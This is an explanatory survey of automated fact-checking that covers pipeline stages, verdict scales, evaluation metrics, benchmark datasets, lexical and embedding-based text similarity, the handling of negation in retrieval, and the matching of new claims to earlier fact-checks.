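# Automated fact-checking with text similarity and emotional language

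## What automated fact-checkers read in a claim

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a claim, a statement that evidence can support or refute, is true. Some programs attempt the whole task, while others do only part of it, such as finding the documents a journalist needs. People still do much of this work by hand. Publishers check their own copy before publication, and organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site launched in 2007, check what politicians and social media users say in public. These organisations publish each result as a fact-check, an article that gives a verdict and the reasons for it. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that a single check can take a professional several hours or even days. Far more claims circulate than people can check at that pace.

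Fact-checking software can measure how similar a claim is to other texts, such as older fact-checks or news reports. It can also examine the claim's wording, including how emotional it is.

### From a post to a verdict

More than 115,000 social media users passed along the claim "Newly Elected Republican Senators Sign Pledge to Eliminate Food Stamp Program in 2015." PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, the lowest score it gives, and Wang (2017) reprints it from PolitiFact's archive in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Researchers largely agree on the stages an automated system would use to check such a claim. One of the fullest versions of these stages comes from CheckThat!, a yearly competition in which research teams run their systems on shared data. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) list them in order as selecting the claim, looking for earlier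 fact-checks of it, retrieving further evidence, reaching a verdict and writing an article that explains the verdict.

Fact-checkers first select which claims to check, because no newsroom can check everything. They usually choose claims that are check-worthy, meaning the general public would want to know whether they are true. Guo and colleagues give "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" as a check-worthy claim and "water is wet" as one that isn't. Opinions on what matters differ between social groups and change over time, so some researchers instead consider whether a claim can be checked. "I woke up at 7 am today" can't be, since nobody can collect the evidence. The food stamp claim meets both criteria because it concerns a large federal programme and fact-checkers can look for the signed pledge.

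The system then searches for earlier fact-checks, because false claims recur in different words. A later post might read "GOP freshmen vow to end food stamps", and a good match would lead to PolitiFact's article. Caulfield (2026), who builds fact-checking software, writes in *Manual fact-checking is over* that most fact-checking repeats older checks, and that professionals sometimes discover an hour into a check that someone has already done it.

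If the system finds no earlier check of the claim, it needs evidence. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Nogueira and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looks for evidence and a trial of it with eleven BBC journalists. A search over about 445,000 documents returned some 5,000 that shared words or names with the claim. The program scored the sentences in those documents for closeness to the claim and kept about 25 on average. A neural network then labelled each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely related to it, and gave a verdict on the whole set. For the food stamp claim, though, the decisive evidence is that the story came from a publication that inconspicuously described itself as a "satirical, parody website". A search that collects only sentences about senators and food stamps could easily miss that description.

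The justification comes last. Guo and colleagues consider a bare list of sources a weak justification, since readers also need the assumptions and reasoning that lead from the sources to the verdict. They also distinguish how convincing an explanation is from how accurately it reflects the model's own reasoning. A convincing explanation can misrepresent that reasoning. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a language model writes whole fact-checking articles, but it first receives the professional fact-checker's verdict and writes towards that conclusion. A newsroom may find such an article useful, but it doesn't record how anyone reached the verdict.

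That system entered one of the three tasks in the 2026 competition:

- Task 1 asked for the scientific paper behind a social media post that mentions a study without linking to it, in English, German and French.
- Task 2 dealt with claims that contain numbers or dates, in English, Spanish and Arabic. Systems ranked several lines of reasoning that a language model had generated for each claim and took a verdict from the best ones.
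- Task 3, new that year and only in English, supplied a claim, its verdict and the evidence, and asked for a full article with citations.

Struß and colleagues report that articles by language models are considerably worse than those by experts, especially at building a coherent argument from the evidence.

### Two signals, and why neither measures truth

Textual proximity is a number that measures how close two texts are in wording or meaning. Systems use it mostly in the middle stages of fact-checking, to pick a few relevant texts out of thousands. Emotion features are numbers that describe a text's overall tone or its specific emotions, such as anger and fear. Developers give them to a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to assign labels. Some of these classifiers predict whether a claim is true or false from its wording, without any evidence.

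The food stamp claim shows what can go wrong with both. The closest text to it on the web was presumably the satirical article whose headline is the claim word for word, and that article is worthless as evidence. Most systems avoid this problem by searching a collection that their developers trust, such as Wikipedia, and treating agreement with it as truth. Even within a trusted collection, closeness does not distinguish support from refutation, because a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. A refuting sentence may also leave out half of what the claim is about. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which a reader can refute with a sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island and never mentions Fiji.

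The food stamp headline is worded like ordinary news, with hardly any emotional words to count. Thorne and Vlachos (2018) make a more general objection in *Automated Fact Checking*: a prediction made without evidence is based on how people write claims, not on the state of the world. For example, "Unemployment is rising" has the same tone wherever and whenever it is written, but it is true only in some countries and years.

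The wording of a claim carries a little information about its accuracy. Wang trained classifiers on the text of PolitiFact statements alone, and the best one chose the correct rating out of six for 27.0% of the test statements, compared with 20.8% for a rule that always gives the most common rating. In *Automated Fact-Checking of Claims in Argumentative Parliamentary Debates*, Naderi and Hirst (2018) found that adding sentiment features did not improve results on 478 statements from the Canadian Parliament.

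### Verdict schemes

The simplest scheme has two labels, true and false. For systems that work from evidence, Guo and colleagues often prefer "supported" and "refuted", because in many cases the software has not assessed whether the evidence is reliable. A common third label is "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to use it for "Shakira is Canadian" even when they had a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships.

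Fact-checking organisations tend to use graded scales. PolitiFact's runs from True through Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False and False to Pants on Fire. The middle grades are for claims that are only partly true. When the British chancellor George Osborne said that real household disposable income was rising, Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the claim half true, because income had risen over one reasonable period and fallen over another. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), who discuss this case in *Fact Checking*, therefore recommend treating the labels as an ordered scale, on which confusing True with Mostly True is a smaller error than confusing True with False. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, use four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last covers both sources that disagree and claims that are technically true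 but mislead by leaving out important context.

The choice of labeling scheme greatly affects the scores. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, cite an earlier test in which the language model GPT-3 judged PolitiFact claims with nearly 70% accuracy using two labels. On the six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for True claims to 47% for Mostly True ones.

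### How researchers score a system

Suppose a system labels 100 claims, of which 20 are in fact false. The counts are invented.

| | System's label: false | System's label: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually false | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Actually true | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, (12 + 68) / 100, or 80%. Precision and recall are calculated for one class at a time. For the class "false", precision is the share of claims labelled false that are false, 12 / 24 = 0.50. Recall is the share of false claims that the system labelled false, 12 / 20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. The same calculation for the class "true" gives 0.87. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over the classes, 0.71, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

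The average matters because accuracy can be misleadingly high when most claims are true. A program that labelled every one of these claims true would also reach 80% accuracy, but it would detect no false ones. Its F1 would be 0.89 for true claims and, by convention, 0 for false ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

In the BBC trial, journalists tested the program on 67 claims and judged 59% of the 488 sentences it retrieved to be relevant. Its verdicts on whole claims were less precise. It was right 56% of the time when it declared a claim supported and 26% of the time when it declared one refuted.

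Some tests also score the evidence a system returns. Thorne and colleagues count a "supported" or "refuted" label as correct only if the system also returned the right sentences. Their baseline system scored 31.87% under that rule. Without the rule, it scored 50.91%, and random guessing would score about 33%.

### The datasets that recur

This research often uses four collections. Wang's LIAR has 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact rated on a six-level scale. FakeNewsNet, by Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), contains whole news articles in two sets. The PolitiFact set has 432 fake and 624 real political stories, and the GossipCop set has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real stories about celebrities. FEVER has 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia and then checked against Wikipedia. AVeriTeC has 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with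 evidence from the web written as questions and answers.

High scores on the GossipCop dataset should be interpreted with care because a classifier could do well by learning one publisher's house style. Shu and colleagues took the fake stories from those that the GossipCop site had rated below 5 out of 10, but they collected the real ones from a single outlet, E! Online, and counted everything it published as real.

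### From the 2014 proposal to language models with search

Checking claims by similarity predates all of these datasets. Vlachos and Riedel examined 221 statements that Channel 4 and PolitiFact had checked, and kept the 106 that they thought could be assessed objectively. They doubted that a classifier could learn truth from the statements alone, because the statements do not contain the necessary knowledge of the world. One alternative they discussed was to find the statements already checked by journalists that were closest in meaning to a new one, and return their label. They noted that this method works for repetitions and paraphrases but cannot label a new claim. Treating a large text collection such as Wikipedia as a set of true statements would let the method cover more claims, though not those that require a calculation.

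Vlachos and Riedel left the journalists' written analyses out of the dataset. The analyses could have helped to train a system, but their language revealed the verdict. One analysis remarked on the "handy effect" of a statistic. A program could have detected the sarcasm and solved part of the task as sentiment analysis, without checking any facts.

Later systems kept the similarity search and added a step to interpret the results. The 2018 baseline of Thorne and colleagues ranked Wikipedia pages and sentences by TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in others. A second model then tested for entailment, or whether one text, if true, makes another true. Neural networks such as BERT soon became markedly better at this test, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026).

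Large language models can now run the whole sequence. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), a model writes web search queries, summarises the articles they return, decides whether to gather more evidence and then gives a verdict with reasons. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.81 on standard benchmarks for a system of this type. The researchers also compared the system with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than 24 hours old, a test much closer to the conditions in which people need such a tool. Caulfield describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photos from social media overnight and finding the work nearly finished in the morning.

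Some of these systems can still work as Vlachos and Riedel described in 2014, by copying the verdict from a similar claim that has already been checked. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models, none newer than March 2025, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Standard models without search reached a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 on the six-point scale, and web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, chosen by their similarity to the claim, GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that the models lack access to the right information. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the three closest 96% of the time, so a model could score highly by copying the verdict.

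## How the closeness of two texts is calculated

A fact-checking system has to rank thousands of texts by their closeness to the claim, whether it is looking for an earlier fact-check or for fresh evidence. Older measures count shared words, and newer ones use neural networks. The difference matters for a claim such as "The vaccine causes infertility". The sentence "No evidence the vaccine causes infertility" repeats every word of the claim but disputes it, while "Jab leaves women unable to conceive" makes the same claim in other words.

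### Counting shared words

Jaccard overlap is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two texts together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The disputing sentence contains all four words of the claim and two others, so its overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The paraphrase shares no words with the claim, so its overlap is 0. A search by this measure would return the disputing sentence first and might never return the paraphrase. Useful evidence seldom shares many words with a claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean overlap of only 0.05 to 0.12 between claims and their gold evidence, the evidence human annotators chose as right, in four fact-checking datasets.

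Jaccard overlap gives every word the same weight, although two texts on unrelated subjects will probably both contain "the". TF-IDF gives rare words more weight. Zhang (2025), in the lecture *BM25, Probabilistic Model*, writes the weight of a word t in a document d as

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / n(t))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number of documents that contain t. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0.

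Suppose a system takes its weights from 10,000 news articles (the counts are invented). "The" and "no" occur in all of them and get 0. "Vaccine", "causes" and "evidence" each occur in 1,000 articles and, with logarithms to base 10, get 1. "Infertility" occurs in only 10 and gets 3. Each sentence then becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and cosine similarity compares two such lists:

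cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator of the cosine is the sum of the products of each word's two weights. The denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the claim and the disputing sentence, the numerator is 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 and the denominator is √11 × √12, so the cosine is 0.96. The paraphrase still gets 0. The weighting makes the contradiction look even closer to the claim than before, because "no" is too common to count toward the score.

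BM25, whose initials stand for "best matching", got its full name, Okapi BM25, from a search system at City University in London. As Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* explains, an earlier probabilistic model suited catalogue records of similar length, but full-text search called for a formula that took account of word frequency and document length. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind it. In its usual form, the score of a document d for a query q is a sum over the words of the query:

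score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × tf(t, d) × (k + 1) / (tf(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × L(d) / L̄))

The factor idf(t) is a rarity weight much like the logarithm in TF-IDF, L(d) is the length of the document, and L̄ is the average document length in the collection. The constants k and b are often set to about 1.2 and 0.75. The constant k limits the effect of repetition. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its rarity weight, and a word that occurs ten times contributes about twice that. However often the word is repeated, its contribution is always less than 2.2 times the weight. The constant b reduces the scores of long documents. In a document of twice the average length, a word that occurs once contributes 0.7 times its rarity weight.

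With the same rarity weights and an average length of six words, BM25 gives the disputing sentence 5.0, the paraphrase 0, and an exact copy of the claim 5.8. The words "no evidence" lower the disputing sentence's score by less than a point, and only because they make it longer.

Ranking a claim close to its denial is dangerous for a system that copies the verdict of the nearest checked statement, a method Vlachos and Riedel discussed in 2014. If the statement nearest to "The vaccine causes infertility" is "No evidence the vaccine causes infertility", labelled "true", the system will label the claim true as well.

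### Embeddings

A neural network can give the paraphrase a high score even though it shares no words with the claim. The network turns each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (often around a thousand), and the system compares two embeddings with the same cosine formula as before. The positions in the list no longer stand for words. The network was trained on enough text in which "jab" and "vaccine" appear in similar surroundings that the two words affect the list in similar ways. A retriever that searches by embeddings is called dense, and one that matches words is called lexical.

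Searching embeddings also takes little computation. A newsroom with 10,000 fact-checks can embed all of them in advance. Comparing a new claim with them then takes one run of the network and 10,000 quick calculations.

Learning from surroundings has a drawback, because opposites occur in the same surroundings too. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with MPNet, a widely used embedding model. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81, while the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" was 0.78, so the denial scored as closer than the emphatic agreement.

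Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found the same with newer models. In one example, human raters judged "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" to be almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Yet eight of nine embedding models gave the first sentence a higher cosine with its simple negation than with the second sentence, and the ninth gave both pairs the same cosine.

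Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among pairs rated as nearly unrelated, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99% of cases. That is defensible, since a negation at least keeps the topic. But the negation was also closer in 52% of cases where people had rated the pair between 0.6 and 0.8, which means roughly equivalent. The second sentence was usually closer than the negation only among the most similar pairs, in 77% of cases.

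The same experiment shows that the same cosine can mean different things in different models. For nearly unrelated pairs, most models gave values between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave values between 0.6 and 1. A rule that counts every cosine above 0.8 as a match may work with one model but give a fact-checker many false matches with another.

### Training with near misses

Developers usually train embedding models by contrast. Each training example consists of a text q, a text p⁺ that should lie close to it, and one or more texts p⁻ that should lie further away. Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which Truong and colleagues define for each example as

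loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, p⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, p⁻))) ]

where sim is the cosine. Suppose the vaccine claim is q, the paraphrase is the right answer and the contradiction is the wrong one, and an untrained network gives them cosines of 0.2 and 0.8. The fraction is then 1.22 / (1.22 + 2.23) = 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. If training reversed the two cosines, the loss would fall to 0.44.

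A random sentence about football is already far from the vaccine claim, so the network learns little from it as a wrong answer. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are wrong answers that resemble the right one. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, a 2026 survey, covers several ways to find them, such as taking passages that BM25 ranks highly although they do not answer the query. Some hard negatives are in fact right answers that nobody had labelled, and training on them pushes good matches away from the query.

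An ordinary hard negative is on the right topic but lacks the answer. To teach a network about negation, the hard negatives have to be negations. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 negate sentences in four ways: with "not", with a word such as "no" or "never", with a prefix such as "un-", and with an opposite. The last kind is hard to detect by looking for negative words. For example, GPT-3.5 negated a sentence about a plane in flight as "The yellow plane is grounded." The researchers used the negated sentences as wrong answers and cautious versions of the originals, with words such as "probably" or "reportedly", as right answers. After filtering, they had about 31,000 original sentences and 248,000 training examples.

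Further training of MPNet on these examples lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and the "hoax" sentence from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the cosine with the "no doubt" sentence to 0.85. The cosine with "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.58, which is discouraging for fact-checking because verdicts often take this form. The training also lowered the model's average score on general retrieval tests from 43.1 to 35.8.

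Cao avoids this drawback by leaving the network unchanged. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the embedding, so Cao can use a set of examples to measure which positions separate paraphrases from negations. The method gives those positions more weight when a task depends on negation and uses the original embedding for other tasks.

### Reading both texts together

An embedding model processes each text separately, so the embedding of a document cannot take account of which claim it will meet. Late-interaction models such as ColBERT loosen this restriction a little. They keep a separate vector for each word or part of a word and compare the vectors at search time:

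score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For each word i of the query, the formula finds the best-matching word j in the document, then adds up the scores of these matches. In the vaccine example, all four words of the claim have a perfect match in the disputing sentence. "No" is not the best match for any of them, so it can affect the score only by slightly changing the vectors of neighbouring words.

A cross-encoder takes the claim and the document as one input and produces a single score for the pair. Each word can then affect how the network processes every other word, so the network can learn that "no evidence" applies to exactly what the claim asserts. This method is slow because nothing can be computed before the claim arrives, so comparing a new claim with 10,000 fact-checks would take 10,000 runs of the network. Most systems therefore use a faster retriever to select perhaps 20 or 100 candidates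 and a cross-encoder to improve their order, a step called reranking. Large language models can also rerank candidates, either by grading each one or by sorting the whole list.

*The Embedder's Dilemma*, a 2026 paper, compared 36 models. On ten tests of sentence similarity, the embedding model Octen-8B scored 88.7 and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more expensive to run, scored 88.5. On six retrieval tests, Octen-8B scored 56.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.5. The language model was therefore better at finding the right document, but not at rating how alike two sentences are.

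### NevIR

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is the standard test of negation in search. It contains 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ only in a negation or a similar reversal. In one pair, about nickel coins, cheaper steel replaced the metal "except in the United States and Canada" in one paragraph and "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas" in the other. For each paragraph, annotators wrote a question that only that paragraph could answer. A model gets credit only if it ranks the two paragraphs correctly for both questions.

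Random ranking succeeds on 25% of pairs, because both rankings in a pair have to be right. Many models did worse. They tended to place the same paragraph first for both questions, which always makes one of the two rankings wrong. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. The table shows the best result for each kind of model in the two studies.

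| Kind of model | Best in 2023 | Best among models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 2.0% | not applicable |
| One embedding per text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction | 19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Language model that sorts a list | none tested | 77.3% |

The TF-IDF score is low by design, so it is weak evidence about lexical search in general. Weller and colleagues had forbidden their annotators to use any word that occurred in only one of the two paragraphs, so a method that counts words could barely tell the paragraphs apart. That rule does not explain why the embedding models also did poorly, even though some of them had been trained with hard negatives.

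The 77.3% is the score of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that much stronger models have since replaced. Reasoning also helped smaller models. *Rank1*, a 2025 paper on rerankers that write out their reasoning before judging a document, reports 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 70.1% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

Training on negation also raises the scores of models that need less computation. Further training by Truong and colleagues raised MPNet's score from 8.1% to 40.6%. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained on NevIR's own examples, an embedding model reached about 50% and a cross-encoder more than 70%. It is less clear that these models learned negation in general, because only the cross-encoder also improved on questions that exclude something, such as which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*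 (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to training data that cover some types of negation and neglect others. In its experiments, models learned NevIR faster from a training set balanced by type of negation.

*NSFL*, a 2026 paper, gains 19 to 25 percentage points without any training. For a negated question, it doubles the document's score and subtracts the document's score for the same question without the negation. This doubles the difference that the negation makes to the score. The method needs both versions of the question, which NevIR supplies and an ordinary search does not. It also adjusts for a negation in the question, whereas in the vaccine example the negation is in the document.

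NevIR presents two paragraphs at a time, but a real search must find them among many others. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore placed the pairs in full lists of search results. A combination of dense and lexical scores ranked 10.8% of the pairs correctly. Reranking the top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with a cross-encoder and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4. The prompt reserved a grade of 1 for passages that contradict a condition in the query or attribute it to the wrong thing.

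The same researchers trained another ranker on only the NevIR pairs, and it scored higher on NevIR but was worse at search. It ranked the right paragraph above the other paragraph in the pair for 56.6% of the questions, compared with 52.3% for the combined scores. But the average position of the right paragraph fell from 4th to 92nd, so a user would no longer have found either paragraph on the first page.

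### CoverageBench-Negate

In November 2026, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues published a much larger test in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They took documents that support a known fact and had a language model rewrite only the supporting passage, so that the document supported the opposite. In a medical text, the statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". The resulting dataset, CoverageBench-Negate, contains 63,372 pairs, each made up of an original document and its edited version.

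On the smallest edits, which changed less than 2% of a document, BM25 scored the original above the twin in 84% of pairs. The dense retrievers Qwen3 and Jina did so in 58% and 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When edits changed more than a quarter of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 61% of pairs, about as often as Qwen3.

These results do not show that BM25 is better at choosing evidence, because neither the original fact nor its negation ever served as the query. The researchers took their 284 queries, such as a request for a report or a question from a conversation, unchanged from *CoverageBench*, an earlier collection (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026). Both documents are on topic for someone who asks about blood counts after an infection, and the benchmark counts both as relevant. There is no correct order for them, so a dense retriever that scores them almost equally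 has made no mistake.

BM25 does not represent meaning, so the originals' higher scores must come from word counts and document length. The rewriting probably removed query words more often than it added them. The test measures how much a small edit changes a score, and the retrievers do differ on that measure. Testing whether they retrieve the right evidence would require running the same pairs with the claims themselves as queries.

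The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only pairs in which both documents were among a retriever's first 1,000 results, so each retriever was tested on a different set. When two people checked 120 of the pairs, one agreed in 88% of cases that the edited document no longer supported the original fact, but the other agreed in only 58%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues also measured the share of relevant facts that appeared in the first 20 results once the negated facts counted too. This share fell by 21% from its starting value for BM25 and by 23 to 24% for the dense retrievers, so the lexical method had hardly any advantage by this measure.

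### When negation matters

Insensitivity to negation can even be useful when searching for an earlier fact-check. The same article is relevant to both "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) negated claims from social media posts and searched for the matching fact-checks, a task like the one in the SemEval-2025 Task 7 competition. With MiniLM, a small embedding model, the ranking score rose by 3.5 points after the negation, and with BM25 it hardly changed. With sentence-t5-large, an embedding model that reacts more strongly to negation, it fell by 27 points.

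A search for evidence should return documents that support the claim and documents that contradict it, which an entailment model can then tell apart. A search based on closeness is not designed to retrieve both. *Negation is Not Semantic*, a 2026 paper on biomedical questions, reports that systems with only a dense retriever missed contradicting studies that a separate search for contradictions could find.

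### Paths in a knowledge graph

Before neural networks dominated the field, some researchers measured the closeness of the things a claim mentions instead of the closeness of texts. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, used a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is a person, place or concept and each link is a recorded fact. They built theirs from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles, which gave them 3 million nodes and about 23 million links. To check "Rome is the capital of Italy", their program looked for a path from Rome to Italy and scored it as

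W(v₁ … vₙ) = 1 / (1 + log k(v₂) + … + log k(vₙ₋₁))

The path starts at the subject v₁ and ends at the object vₙ, and k(v) is the number of links of node v. A direct link scores 1 because it has no nodes in between. Otherwise the program takes the path with the highest score. A connection through an obscure node scores higher than one through a node such as "United States", which is connected to almost everything. With natural logarithms, a path through a single node scores 0.30 if that node has 10 links and 0.08 if it has 100,000.

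For the main test, the researchers paired every subject with every object, which produced many false statements such as "Rome is the capital of India". They deleted the direct links for the true statements so that the program could not look them up. A true statement scored higher than a false one 95% of the time for film directors and their films, 98% for American presidents and their spouses, 95% for the capitals of countries and 61% for the capitals of American states. Guessing would give 50%. For statements about people's degrees and employers, the scores rose with human judges' ratings.

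These figures are impressive for such a simple formula, but the statements suited it. The program recorded only that a subject and object were linked, not how, so "The vaccine causes infertility" and "The vaccine prevents infertility" would get the same score. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that negation would need a more sophisticated measure. They also left out facts whose object was a date or a measurement, which excludes many claims that politicians make.

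*Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, a 2017 paper, tried to fix the first of these faults. Its method, Knowledge Stream, combines several short paths instead of using only one. It also takes the relation into account, measuring how similar two relations are by how often they occur together in the graph. The search for successive paths could be slow when the subject of a claim had many connections.

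## Matching a new claim to earlier fact-checks

The most direct use of text similarity is to find out whether someone has already checked a claim, which researchers call claim matching. Public figures often repeat themselves. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) notes that Donald Trump had made one claim more than 80 times. The paper was the first to define and test claim matching as a separate task. Given a new claim and a collection of checked ones, a program should rank the checked claims that help verify all or part of the new one above the rest.

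The data came from links that PolitiFact's staff had made between 768 remarks in speeches and debates and the site's earlier fact-checks. Some pairs are trivial to match, such as a remark about Richard Nixon's tax returns that repeats the checked claim word for word. Others share hardly any words. For example, PolitiFact linked "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to its check of the claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders".

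BM25 did well on these pairs. When it searched the full articles, its first ten results included a correct match for 70% of the test remarks, and reranking its first 100 results raised this to 74%. When it searched only the one-sentence claims, it reached 53%, compared with 48% for the best embedding model of the time, though embedding models have since overtaken it.

### The search

Lenc, Cífka and colleagues (2025), in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, describe one of the simpler recent systems, which works on English translations of all texts:

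1. Before any post arrives, the system joins the title of each fact-check to the claim it covers and stores an embedding of the result.
2. When a post arrives, the system adds any text found in attached images and embeds the whole with the same model.
3. It calculates the cosine between the post and every stored fact-check, and returns the ten nearest.

Many systems then rerank the candidates with a slower model. Finally, a person or a program checks whether any candidate makes the same claim as the post.

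A reranker cannot recover a fact-check that the first search missed, and small edits to a post can cause such misses. Magomere and colleagues replaced all the names in posts with alternatives, such as a nickname for a politician. BM25's ranking score fell by 12 points in searches of short claims and by 19 in searches of full articles. The score of NV-Embed-v2, the large embedding model that Lenc and colleagues found best, barely fell on short claims but dropped 13 points on full articles, and reranking recovered little of that loss. Typing a post in capitals lowered one small embedding model's score by 35 points. Some of these losses are easy to prevent. Converting all text to lower case prevents the loss from capitals, and when GPT-4o rewrote misspelt posts in a standard form before the search, another small model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

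### SemEval-2025 Task 7

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest comparison of such systems, a competition that drew on the MultiClaim dataset. MultiClaim contains 205,751 fact-checked claims from 142 organisations and 28,092 posts from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The organisers matched posts to fact-checks using links that fact-checkers had left, either in ClaimReview, a machine-readable summary attached to many fact-checks, or in the warnings that Facebook and Instagram show on flagged posts. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 links and found no errors. For the test, the organisers collected newer posts in the same way, up to March 2024.

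In one track, systems searched only fact-checks in the language of the post. The training data covered Arabic, English, French, German, Malay, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, and the test added Polish and Turkish without warning. In the other track, the matching fact-check could be in any language, and systems had to match 4,000 posts in 14 languages against 272,447 fact-checks in 11 languages. Of the 5,322 correct pairs, 2,337 joined a Hindi post to an English fact-check.

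The organisers scored each system by success@10:

success@10 = (posts with at least one linked fact-check in the first ten results) / (all posts)

The table gives the results of four teams and of BM25, which searched English translations. The scores for matching within a single language are averages over the ten languages.

| System | Within a language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI, first in both tracks | 0.96 | 0.86 |
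| RACAI, one embedding model with further training | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| TIFIN India, embeddings and a language model as reranker | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| UWBa, embeddings without further training | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| BM25 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The winning team submitted no paper, so its method is unknown. RACAI did as well without reranking as TIFIN India did with it, and Peng and colleagues consider the evidence on reranking inconclusive. They are clearer about training, noting that several of the best teams had trained their embedding models further on matching pairs, often with hard negatives.

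Scores also depended on how many fact-checks a system had to search. PINGAN AI scored 1.00 in Malay, where there were 686 fact-checks, and 0.92 in English, where there were 145,287.

Results were generally lower in Polish and Turkish, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that systems still generalise poorly to languages absent from training. But part of the difference may come from the posts or their translations, because BM25, which does not learn from example pairs, also scored below its average of 0.81 in Polish (0.73) and Turkish (0.79). The winner scored 0.93 in Polish, the same as in Portuguese and slightly higher than in English.

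### What success@10 leaves out

Success@10 counts a match in tenth place the same as one in first. When Lenc and colleagues counted only the first five results in a cross-language trial, their best model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The model placed about half of the correct fact-checks in the first three results.

A more serious gap is that every test post has a match, because the organisers started with posts that fact-checkers had already linked. A system never has to report that a post has no match, and it can return ten fact-checks for any text without lowering its score. Many posts that reach a newsroom make claims that nobody has checked, and the winning score of 0.96 does not measure how often a system would attach an old fact-check to one of these claims.

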